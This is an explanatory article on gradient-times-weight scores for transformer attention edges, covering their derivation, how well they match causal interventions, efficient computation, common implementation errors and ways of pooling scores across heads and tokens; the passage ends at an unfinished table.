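# Gradient-times-weight scores for attention edges, and how well they match causal intervention

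## Attention edges, gradients and interventions

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. For each link between two positions, they compute an attention weight, which sets how much information passes from the source. A language model computes hundreds of millions of these weights for a prompt of a page or two. To find which links mattered for an output, researchers often multiply each weight by a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in that weight, and rank the links by the product. This ranking takes little compute, and researchers can test it by removing a link, running the model again and measuring how the output changes.

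### How a transformer links tokens

A language model should continue the fragment "Anna paid Tom, so Tom thanked" with "Anna". The fragment has seven tokens, counting the comma as one. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation with stacks of six layers, while large language models have dozens.

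Inside a layer, an attention head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle the weights, and values carry the content. To update position i, here "thanked", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position j and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key vector. This gives a score s_ij for each j. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors:

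A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Suppose the scores at "thanked" are 2 for "Anna", 1 for "paid", 0 for the first "Tom" and far below zero for the other four tokens. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 and nearly 0 for the rest. The value vector of "Anna" gets two thirds of the weight, but it will contribute little if it is short.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head can link "thanked" to "Anna" while another links it to the previous word. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

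A model that predicts the next token must not have access to later tokens. The causal mask blocks this access by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. "Paid" can attend to "Anna" and itself, and "thanked" can attend to all seven positions. Each head therefore has 7 × 8 / 2 = 28 links instead of 49. Much of the older evidence on attention comes from BERT, a Google model that has no causal mask and uses all 49.

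The layer adds a head's output to the vector at a position instead of replacing the vector. By the last layer, the vector at "thanked" is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and feed-forward steps have added, apart from some rescaling. Interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. A Bau Lab course page credits the idea to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Cutting one link removes one term from the sum at that point, and later layers work with the terms that remain.

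An attention edge is the link from a source position j to a reading position i in one head of one layer. For example, the link from "Anna" to "thanked" in the third head of layer 10 is one edge, and the link between the same two words in the fourth head is another. A head contains all the edges between all the positions. A token sends information along edges in every head and also persists in its own residual stream. Removing a whole head or a whole token therefore gives only indirect evidence about any single edge.

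### Loss, gradient and intervention

The loss measures how bad a prediction is. For next-token prediction, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the correct token is "Anna" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30.

A gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to some number in the network. If the slope for the edge from "Anna" to "thanked" is −0.6, then raising that attention weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.006. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training neural networks, computes the slope for every internal number in a single backward pass from the loss towards the input. The edge's score is its weight times its slope, 0.67 × −0.6, or about −0.40. To first order, this means the loss would rise by 0.40 if the weight fell to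 zero. The estimate uses only the slope at the current weight and is made without removing the edge.

Intervening on a model means overwriting a value inside it while it runs, letting the later layers run on the new value, and comparing the output with that of an unmodified run. There are several ways to do this to an edge. Zeroing sets the weight on "Anna" to 0 after the softmax, so the remaining weights, 0.24 and 0.09, sum to only 0.33. Masking removes the edge before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow to 0.73 and 0.27. Activation patching replaces a component's value with the one it takes on another input, such as a sentence in which Maria paid Tom.

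When a score and an intervention disagree, the intervention should be trusted, because it measures the effect of an edge directly. Trained networks are unusually easy to experiment on, since every number in them can be inspected and replaced, and the same input gives the same output apart from small numerical noise. An experimenter can change one edge, hold the input and the parameters fixed, and attribute the whole difference in the output to that change. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes activation patching as a direct computation of causal attributions. A gradient-times-weight score is computed from an unmodified run, so it is a prediction about the experiment that the experiment can refute.

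The interventions used to test these scores vary. Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, and Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants and "little consensus" on how to run it. An intervention can also put a network in a state that never occurred in training, and the result may then reflect that disruption more than the edge's role. For that reason, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, rescaled the remaining weights after each removal. A claim that a score is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention used to test it.

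### Half a billion edges

Intervening on every edge would make scores unnecessary, but it takes too much compute to be practical. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each, a common shape at seven or eight billion parameters, has 1,024 heads. On a 1,000-token prompt, the causal mask leaves 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 pairs of positions per head, or about 512 million edges in total. Removing each edge in turn takes one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) per edge. At a hundred forward passes a second, a single prompt would take 59 days. A prompt twice as long has about four times as many edges. Testing every pair of edges, to find those that back each other up, would take about 10¹⁷ runs.

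Kramár and colleagues describe the same problem for activation patching, where the compute needed for a full sweep grows in proportion to the number of components. According to Google DeepMind's page for *AtP*, such sweeps take "millions to billions of forward passes" in state-of-the-art models.

One backward pass scores all 512 million edges. Attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation of activation patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate every patch between a pair of inputs, according to the post *Attribution Patching*. Estimating the effect of zeroing needs only one forward and one backward pass, because zero replaces the activations from the second input.

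Kramár and colleagues propose using the gradient estimate as a filter, scoring every component and then patching only those that rank near the top. This seems the right way to use a ranking of edges too. Missing an important edge is then the more serious error, because an edge with a score near zero is never tested, whereas a high score for a useless edge wastes only one experiment.

### The dispute over attention weights

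The attention weight alone can also serve as a score, and it takes even less compute because it needs no backward pass. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and heatmaps of attention over words became common in papers on language processing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption behind these heatmaps, that attention explains a model's predictions. If it does, they argued, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

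Their main models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They ranked the words in each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Attention agreed no better with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records the change in the output. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other noticeably better than attention agreed with either.

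When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM had lowered the correlation by mixing information from the whole text into every position before attention was applied. A transformer mixes information between positions in every layer. By layer 20, a large attention weight on the position of "Anna" is a weight on whatever information has accumulated there, which may have little to do with the name.

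The second test was to find different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the model's attention was concentrated on the word "waste". Another distribution favoured "was" and gave essentially the same output, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. There were exceptions, such as the hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few strongly indicative words determined the prediction and shuffling the attention changed it considerably.

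Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the rest. They argued that a model's attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so weights chosen separately for each text, outside training, are not a rival explanation. The search for these weights also had a lot of freedom, because an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On AG News, a classifier with equal weights on all words reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention.

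In their most telling experiment, they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from an adversarially trained model. Attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter, but this doesn't mean they correctly rank words by their effect on the output. Serrano and Smith tested that ranking by erasing attended items, and judged attention to be a noisy predictor that gradient-based rankings often beat.

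Most of this evidence comes from small BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020). For transformers, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) showed in *Self-Attention Attribution* that a BERT head had large attention weights on the marker that separates two sentences, but those links had small scores when gradients were included. This compares the two scores without removing any edges, so it cannot settle which is right.

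There are also two arguments against the bare weight that don't depend on correlations. First, the softmax fixes the weight before the value vector or any later layer is used. Second, the weight is the same for every output. The weight on "Anna" is 0.67 whether we want to explain why the model favours "Anna" or why it gives "Tom" a low probability. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) raise this second objection in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* against attention rollout, a method that multiplies attention maps across layers and produces one fixed picture per input. A gradient depends on the chosen output and on everything downstream of the weight.

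### From pixels to attention edges

The idea of combining gradients with attention weights came from work on image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass, and used its size to map which pixels matter. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this map, alongside Grad-CAM, which uses averaged gradients to weight the feature maps inside the network. Chefer and colleagues trace the practice of multiplying a gradient by the activation to a method called Gradient × Input. In 2019 Serrano and Smith ranked attention weights by the same kind of product. Transformer variants followed in 2020, when Hao and colleagues averaged the gradient over a series of steps from zero attention up to the actual weights, and Chefer and colleagues combined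 the gradient with a relevance score instead of the weight. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) returned to the plain attention weight, kept the positive products and averaged them over heads. *Grad-SAM* (2022) applied a similar method to BERT. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) credits the 2021 method with introducing gradient correction of attention maps, but Hao and colleagues had published theirs the year before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) brought the product to the study of language models in *Label Words are Anchors*, using it to trace how GPT2-XL draws on the examples in its prompt. Its use across layers is still disputed. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) objects that a gradient-weighted entry is already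 a contribution to the output, so multiplying such entries from layer to layer, as rollout does with plain weights, does not produce another contribution.

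## What the product measures and how to compute it

### From a head's output to the score

An attention weight affects the loss only through the output of its own head at one position, so its gradient is a dot product of two vectors.

The learned matrix that combines the heads of a layer, the output projection, consists of one slice per head. Let v_j be the value vector at position j after multiplication by its head's slice, so that it has as many coordinates as the residual stream. The head then adds this vector to the residual stream at position i:

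o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Let g_i = ∂L/∂o_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, with one slope per coordinate. Now raise A_ij by a small amount ε and hold the other weights and the value vectors fixed. The output at i moves by ε v_j, and the loss changes by ε (g_i · v_j). This gives

∂L/∂A_ij = g_i · v_j

score_ij = A_ij (g_i · v_j)

Both lines are exact, and g_i includes the effect of every later layer. We need the straight-line assumption only when we use the score to predict the effect of a large change, such as removing the edge.

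The score equals A_ij |g_i| |v_j| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient g_i and the value vector v_j. An edge with a weight of 0.9 scores near zero if its value vector is short, if the loss hardly responds to the head's output at that position, or if the value vector is perpendicular to the gradient. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector would correct for only the first case. For example, an edge can carry a lot of information about the tense of "paid" that has no bearing on whether the next token is "Anna" or "Tom".

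Suppose a head reads from two tokens with weights A = (0.6, 0.4) and value vectors v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0, 1), so its output is o = (0.6, 0.4). Let the gradient of the loss at that output be g = (−2, 0.5). The slopes are g · v_1 = −2 and g · v_2 = 0.5, and the scores are 0.6 × −2 = −1.2 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The second edge has two thirds the weight of the first, but its score is a sixth as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign, so it pushes the loss the other way.

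### Predicting the effect of zeroing

Zeroing an edge changes its weight by −A_ij. A Taylor expansion writes the new loss as the old loss, plus the slope times the change, plus terms in higher powers of the change:

L(edge zeroed) = L − A_ij ∂L/∂A_ij + ½ A_ij² ∂²L/∂A_ij² − …

To a first-order approximation, zeroing the edge changes the loss by −A_ij ∂L/∂A_ij, which is the score with its sign reversed.

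In the two-token example, zeroing the first weight moves the output from (0.6, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). The dot product of this change, (−0.6, 0), with g is +1.2, so the loss should rise by 1.2. Zeroing the second weight should lower the loss by 0.2. A negative score therefore marks an edge that helps the prediction, and a positive score marks one that hurts it. The signs swap if the researcher differentiates a quantity that rises when the model does well, such as the log-probability of the correct token, so two rankings can have opposite signs throughout and still agree completely.

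The estimate applies only to zeroing the edge's weight. Masking the first edge would also raise the other weight from 0.4 to 1, so estimating its effect needs a different formula.

With the usual next-token cross-entropy loss, the scores are in natural-log units (nats), so they are easy to convert into probabilities. The edge from "Anna" to "thanked" had a score of about −0.40, so zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.40. That multiplies the probability of the correct token by e^−0.40, or 0.67. If the model gave "Anna" a probability of 0.9, the estimate after zeroing is 0.60. Some estimates are clearly wrong when converted this way. Suppose another edge in that run scored +0.5. Zeroing it should take the loss from 0.11 to −0.39, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the higher-order terms must be large for that edge.

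### Adding up a row

The scores of all the edges into one position have a simple total:

Σ_j A_ij (g_i · v_j) = g_i · Σ_j A_ij v_j = g_i · o_i

In the example, −1.2 + 0.2 = −1.0, which matches g · o = −2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4. Reversing the sign of this total gives the first-order estimate for zeroing the head's entire output at that position. Adding these estimates over all reading positions gives the estimate for switching the head off.

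Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used this larger total to choose which heads to prune, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They attached a gate ξ_h to each head, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and differentiated the loss with respect to the gate. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂ξ_h = Att_h(x)ᵀ ∂L/∂Att_h(x)

where Att_h(x) is the head's output on input x, treated as a vector. Their importance score is the absolute value of this number, averaged over inputs. Wang and colleagues cite the paper for the Taylor expansion behind their own score. Moving from heads to edges only requires more gates: if every edge has a gate of its own, the gradient with respect to that gate is A_ij ∂L/∂A_ij.

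A head's total score can be small even when its edges have large scores, because positive and negative scores cancel. If one edge into a position scores +5 and another −5, the head scores zero there, although zeroing either edge should have a large effect. A head can also have a large total that comes from hundreds of edges, each too small to appear near the top of a ranking.

Saha Roy (2026) tested the estimate on whole heads in *Characterize Then Distill*, a study of how the language model Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. One backward pass scored all 1,600 heads. For each decision, Saha Roy then tested the top 40 heads, plus the 16 that had ranked highest overall so far, by replacing each head's output with its average over the document. The paper describes the gradient scores as only moderately faithful to the exact effects of these replacements. Zeroing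 a single edge is usually a smaller change than replacing a whole head's output, so the estimate may be more accurate for edges, but this experiment did not test that.

### Choosing the loss and the position

The backward pass starts from a single number, and the resulting ranking of edges is specific to that number. Wang and colleagues give cross-entropy as an example of a classification loss. At a single position, log-probability gives the same scores with opposite signs.

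A logit difference is narrower than cross-entropy. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Subtracting the logit for "Tom" from the logit for "Anna" isolates the choice between the two names. An edge that raises the logits of all names equally lowers the probability of other words, so it can have a large cross-entropy score, but its logit-difference score is zero.

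Saha Roy used a version with many competitors, the logit of the chosen token minus the log of the summed exponentials of the competitors' logits. If the competitors are all the other tokens in the vocabulary, this margin equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen token. The two kinds of score then differ only by a factor:

cross-entropy score = −(1 − p) × margin score

Cross-entropy and margin scores give the same order of importance on a single prompt, but their averages across prompts can be very different. When p is 0.9, the cross-entropy scores are a tenth the size of the margin scores, and when p is 0.999 they are a thousandth. An average of cross-entropy scores over many prompts therefore mostly reflects the prompts where the model was unsure or wrong. In Saha Roy's data, the median margin for the first letter of a code was 6.02 nats, which corresponds to a probability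 of about 0.998 against the competitors. At that margin, the gradient of cross-entropy over the same alternatives would be about 0.24% of the margin's gradient. A margin or logit difference is the better default for a ranking averaged over prompts, unless the aim is to study the model's mistakes.

A language model's logits at one position predict the next token, so the researcher has to take the loss one position before the token of interest. An answer with several tokens involves a separate choice at each one. Qwen3-14B, for example, writes the diagnosis code N18.9 as five tokens: N, 1, 8, a full stop and 9. The N indicates a broad clinical area, and the 9 separates the code from its neighbour N18.1. To study the choice between these two codes, the researcher has to compute the margin for the final token, using the logits at the full stop.

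The model relies on partly different heads for these choices. One head ranked first for all of them, but the heads specific to separating similar codes ranked near the bottom for the other choices. Saha Roy also ran the procedure at positions in ordinary prose, with a random letter as the target, where the model was not choosing a code. Even there, 309 heads had a significantly positive effect and 282 had a significantly negative one. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's importance at these positions from its importance at the real decisions. Edge rankings need a similar control, because an edge can score highly for supporting the model's general ability to produce text.

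### Running the computation

With an attention implementation that stores its matrices, the procedure takes a few lines. In this pseudocode, q is the position of "thanked" and A[l] holds the weights of every head in layer l after the softmax:

```
logits = model(tokens)              # keep each A[l] and its gradient
m = logits[q, "Anna"] - logits[q, "Tom"]
m.backward()                        # one backward pass
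for l in layers:
    score[l] = A[l] * A[l].grad     # entry by entry
```

Since m is a logit difference, a positive score marks an edge that favours "Anna". Dropout, which randomly deletes values during training, should be off so that the scores don't differ from run to run. The model must also record the operations needed for backpropagation, which text-generation code normally skips to save memory. A second target, such as the probability of a comma, needs another backward pass but can reuse the forward pass.

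This code doesn't work on many models in their usual configuration because they compute attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention. A fused kernel does the dot products, softmax and weighted sum in one GPU operation. It processes the attention matrix in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the output and discards the attention weights, then recomputes the blocks during the backward pass. The full matrix is never stored in the GPU's main memory, so the code has no attention weights or gradients to multiply.

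The simplest remedy is to switch to an unfused implementation, which most libraries still offer. The identity ∂L/∂A_ij = g_i · v_j provides another. The fused kernel still takes queries, keys and values as inputs and returns the head's output, and the program can save all of these along with the gradient at the output. It can then rebuild the scores after the backward pass, one block of reading positions at a time:

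```
for each layer, each head, each block R of reading positions:
    A = softmax(mask(Q[R] @ K.T / sqrt(d_k)))
    score = A * (G[R] @ V.T)
```

Here @ is matrix multiplication and .T is the transpose. The rows of G are gradients, and the product G[R] @ V.T contains every dot product g_i · v_j for the block. Taking both vectors from before the output projection gives the same result as taking both from after it, but takes less computation, since a value vector typically has 128 coordinates before the projection and several thousand after it. The queries and keys must already include any positional encoding that the model applies to them. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the code has to pair each head with the right set.

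This method saves a lot of memory on long prompts. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a 1,000-token prompt produces 1,024 attention matrices with a million entries each. At two bytes per entry, the weights take 2 GB and their gradients another 2 GB. At 10,000 tokens, the total is about 410 GB. This method instead stores queries, keys, values and output gradients, which have 4,096 coordinates each per layer. They take about 1 MB per token, or 1 GB at 1,000 tokens and 10 GB at 10,000. The two approaches use the same amount of memory at roughly 256 tokens.

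The scores also take up space. A 10,000-token prompt has about 51 billion edges under the causal mask, so a program should keep only the highest scores, or running totals for groups of edges, as it goes through the blocks. If only the edges into one position matter, the program needs just one row per head. Saha Roy's prompts ran to about 106,000 tokens. At that length, one full attention matrix takes 22 GB, while the row for one reading position takes about 340 MB across all 1,600 heads.

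### Errors that go unnoticed

Several mistakes in this computation produce no error message and give plausible-looking heatmaps. One is detaching the gradient at the input to each layer's attention and feed-forward steps. The backward pass still reaches every layer along the residual stream, but g_i then includes only the direct path from the head's output to the logits and leaves out the output's effects through later attention and feed-forward steps.

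Suppose a head in layer 10 copies "Anna" to the position of "paid", and a head in layer 20 carries that information to "thanked". With the gradient detached, the layer 10 edge scores exactly zero, because the direct path from "paid" never reaches the prediction at "thanked". When the loss comes from one position q, some edges into other positions should have non-zero scores in the layers below the last. If all of these scores are zero, the backward pass has lost the indirect paths.

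It is easy to sum the loss over many positions by mistake, because training code normally averages it over the whole text. On a 1,000-token prompt, the average covers 999 predictions, so the one under study gets about a thousandth of the weight. Edges that help with routine predictions, such as the second half of a common phrase, can then rank highest. An edge that lowers the loss by 0.3 at one position and raises it by 0.3 at another scores zero because the two effects cancel.

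This mistake can be detected in the last layer. That layer's output at a position affects only the prediction at that position, so with a loss taken at q, all its edges into other positions must score exactly zero. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT2-XL, the scores of edges into the label words of the prompt's examples fell with depth, while edges from those words to the final position came to dominate. Part of this pattern follows from the architecture, because with a loss at the final position, edges into the earlier label words must reach zero by the last layer, whatever the model has learned.

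A program can also record the gradient one step too early, at the scores s_ij that enter the softmax, where it equals A_ij (g_i · v_j − g_i · o_i). In the two-token example, the values are −0.6 and 0.6, which makes the two edges look equally important. These gradients always sum to zero within each row, whereas gradients taken after the softmax generally do not.

The most widespread error, which appears in print, is to replace the element-wise product with a matrix product. Wang and colleagues (2023) define a score "for each element of the attention matrix", with entry (i, j) for the flow from word j to word i. This requires the element-wise product A ⊙ G, where G is the matrix of gradients ∂L/∂A, but at least one version of their paper prints the matrix product AᵀG. Two later papers that cite the study for the method also print the transposed form. They are *WisdoM* (Wang, Ding and colleagues,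 2024), a method for judging sentiment from images and text, and *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning.

The transpose probably came from Michel, Levy and Neubig's formula. There, Att_h(x) is a vector, so multiplying its transpose by another vector gives a single number, their dot product. When A and G are matrices, AᵀG is also a matrix. Its entry (a, b) is Σ_i A_ia G_ib, which multiplies the weight on source position a by the gradient for source position b and sums over all reading positions i. Only the diagonal is easy to interpret. Entry (j, j) is the total score of all edges that leave position j.

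We can show the problem by completing the two-token example. Suppose the head described above is reading at token 2 and the gradient at token 1 is (0.3, 0.9). Token 1 attends only to itself because of the causal mask.

| Edge | Weight | Gradient | A ⊙ G | AᵀG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 to token 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| token 2 to token 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 |
| token 1 to token 2 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
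| token 2 to token 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The matrix product gives its largest value to the edge from token 2 to token 1, which the causal mask forbids. The edge with the highest correct score drops to third place in absolute value. Both products have the same shape, so using the wrong one doesn't raise an error. In a model with a causal mask, any non-zero score for an edge from a later token to an earlier one is a sign that the code used the wrong product.

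The code may have been correct even though the formula is misprinted. *METER* averages its scores over pairs of positions in the correct order, which suggests that Li and colleagues intended the element-wise product. *WisdoM* has a second inconsistency. It defines entry (k, j) as the flow from word j to word k, but lists the pairs for the flow from context to prediction with the context first. With the element-wise product, the pairs as printed are edges from the prediction back to earlier text, where the causal mask makes every score zero. The reported scores are not zero, so the code did not combine that product with those pairs, but we can't tell from the formulas what it computed instead. For anyone reimplementing the score, the derivation is a safer starting point than the formulas in these papers.

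A numerical test catches most of these mistakes. It involves multiplying one attention weight by 1.01 after the softmax, rerunning the model and comparing the losses. The loss should change by 1% of the edge's score, so a score of −1.2 predicts a fall of 0.012. With a fused kernel, adding 0.01 A_ij v_j to the head's output has the same effect. The test needs 32-bit arithmetic because in the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so the change could disappear in rounding. Passing the test confirms that the code computes the right slope, but a 1% change is too small to test whether that slope predicts the effect of reducing the weight to zero.

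## Choosing signs, pooling and paths across layers

A correct implementation returns one signed score per edge. Researchers combine these scores across heads, the tokens of a phrase, and layers to get a readable ranking. Each step discards information and can change which link ranks first.

### Combining heads

Most published rankings give one number to each pair of positions in a layer. Suppose the edge between two positions scores +0.5 in one head and −0.5 in another. Adding the scores and then taking the absolute value, |Σ_h A ⊙ G|, gives 0. Taking absolute values before adding, Σ_h |A ⊙ G|, gives 1. Keeping only the positive scores gives 0.5. The table compares this pair with two others.

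| Scores in the two heads | Signed sum | Absolute value after summing | Absolute value before summing | Positive part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| +0.3 and +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.4 and −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Every pair ranks first under at least one of these rules.

The negative of the signed sum is the first-order estimate of how the output changes when the edge between positions i and j is zeroed in every head of the layer at once. If two heads score +0.5 and −0.5, the sum is 0 and predicts no change from this joint cut, although cutting either edge alone should change the output by 0.5. Taking the absolute value after summing keeps the size of the joint estimate but loses its direction. Taking absolute values before summing adds up the estimated sizes of the separate cuts. This total doesn't predict the result of any one experiment,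 but it is better for deciding which edges to test because scores can't cancel. A ranking of single edges can avoid the problem by keeping the heads separate and sorting by |A_ij G_ij|.

Wang and colleagues summed over the heads before taking the absolute value. They note that the other order gave "quite similar results", but they don't report those numbers. Their curves average the scores over groups of token pairs and over many test examples, so the two orders could produce similar curves and still rank individual pairs differently.

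Taking absolute values also makes competing answers indistinguishable. The scores for the margin of "Anna" over "Tom" are the negatives of the scores for "Tom" over "Anna", so their absolute values are identical. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* found that, in image classifiers, maps made with absolute gradients outlined objects but could not separate one class from another.

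### Dropping the negative scores

*Grad-SAM* ranks the words of a text by how much they support a BERT classifier's prediction. It sets negative gradients to zero and adds up the rest. With j as the source token, its score is

r_j = (1 / LMN) Σ_l Σ_m Σ_i A_ij · max(G_ij, 0)

where L, M and N are the numbers of layers, heads per layer and tokens. The gradient is that of the logit for the correct class, so positive scores mark edges that support it.

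Dropping negative scores prevents many small ones from outweighing a large positive one in the sum. BERT-base has 144 heads, so in a text of 128 tokens each token is the source of 18,432 edges. The *Grad-SAM* experiments showed that many of these edges have weights close to zero and negative gradients. If 18,000 of them scored −0.0001 each, they would total −1.8 and outweigh a single edge with a score of +1.

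To first order, though, those small negative effects are as real as the large positive one, and cutting all the token's edges would remove both. The trimmed score therefore measures only support and no longer estimates the net effect of cutting those edges. Trimming did improve the word rankings in the paper's masking tests, possibly because thousands of tiny slopes add more noise than signal.

Anyone reimplementing *Grad-SAM* should check whether to sum rows or columns. The paper describes summing a token's row, which in the usual layout contains the edges where that token reads from others. But its stated aim is to measure the attention a token receives, which is in the column. The code probably summed columns, because a row of plain attention weights always sums to 1, so row sums could not have ranked the words in the paper's attention-only baseline.

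The 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues gives individual edges the same score as *Grad-SAM*. Attention weights are never negative, so multiplying by the positive part of the gradient is the same as taking the positive part of the product. They then average over heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺

They use gradients here because heads differ in importance, so a simple average of attention maps is misleading. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for models that take both images and text, goes further by weighting each head in proportion to its importance instead of averaging them equally.

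Chefer and colleagues only briefly justified discarding negative values in their 2020 method, saying they kept the positive values as "resembling positive relevance", and the 2021 method followed that precedent. They had criticised attention rollout for giving high scores to tokens whose positive and negative contributions should have cancelled. Keeping only the positive part has a similar effect, since a token with scores of +0.5 and −0.5 still gets a score of 0.5.

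Keeping only the positive scores is also wrong if the researcher differentiates a loss. Edges that help the prediction then have negative scores, so this step removes them and keeps the harmful ones. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes its target as a token-level cross-entropy and keeps positive gradients as a sign that an edge is "useful for the current prediction". With the usual form of cross-entropy, this is correct only if the code reverses the sign somewhere.

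### Keeping the sign

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep negative contributions throughout. Their method, BiCAM, explains vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. A special classification token collects information from the patches, and the model predicts the class from it. For patch j, BiCAM computes

mask_j = Σ_l Σ_h α_j (g · v_j)

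where g is the gradient of the class logit at the classification token's head output, v_j is the patch's value vector and α_j is a softened attention weight. Since g · v_j is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, this is the signed gradient-times-weight score for edges into the classification token, except for the softening.

BiCAM softens the weights by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. In the earlier example with "Anna", this would turn weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The product then no longer estimates the effect of zeroing, because the model never used those weights. Su and Luo chose the setting by how well the maps overlapped with labelled objects. The overlap was 0.37 with softening and 0.105 with the model's own weights, but the results were much closer on a patch-removal test, at 0.463 and 0.447. Softening mostly improved the match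 with human-drawn outlines, which matters little to someone who wants to know which edges the model used.

On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative ones when the target is "tusker", and the signs reverse when the target is "zebra". Su and Luo also summarise the balance in one number by dividing the sum of the positive scores by the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. They warn that a negative score describes the effect of a very small change, "rather than strict counterfactual absence". A negative score on the zebra therefore doesn't prove that removing the zebra would raise the "tusker" logit.

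Signed scores work less well when the target has no clear competitor. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, signed scores separated the animals in two-class pictures but gave poor maps for single-class pictures. The paper attributes this to the other 999 classes, which all use evidence from the same object, so their combined influence on the gradient has no clear direction. Using the difference between two logits as the target fixes this by specifying a competitor.

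The paper applied that remedy to a photograph of a bald eagle that the dataset had labelled "kite", another bird of prey. The signed map for the two classes showed that the eagle's white head counted as evidence for "kite". The training images for "kite" included many bald eagles. A map of positive scores for "kite" alone would not have separated the features that favour "kite" from those the two classes share.

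Hao and colleagues also add heads with their signs, but they change the gradient itself. A slope measured at the actual attention weights can be almost flat when the model is already confident, even if attention produced that confidence. They therefore scale all the weights in one layer from zero up to their actual values and average the gradient along the way:

Attr_h = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

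F is the model's output, such as the probability of the correct label, and α sets how much of the layer's attention is switched on. In practice they average over 20 steps. A layer's attributions then add up to approximately F(A) − F(0), the total effect of that layer's attention. If the label has a probability of 0.95 normally and 0.50 with the layer's attention switched off, the attributions sum to about 0.45.

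This total comes from scaling every edge in the layer together, so an edge's share of it can differ from the effect of removing that edge alone. The method also needs 240 backward passes for BERT, at twenty steps for each of its 12 layers, while the plain score needs one.

### From tokens to phrases

A ranking of tokens is hard to read when the question is about names, sentences or documents, so researchers pool the scores of the tokens inside each span. For example, three spans in a longer prompt about Anna and Tom might have these scores, with the logit difference as the target. The edge from the single token "Anna" into the final position scores 0.30. Each of the eight tokens in "who had just come back from the bank" scores 0.05. In "and gave the waiter a very large tip", one token scores 0.36 and the other seven score −0.02 each.

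| Span | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Largest | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
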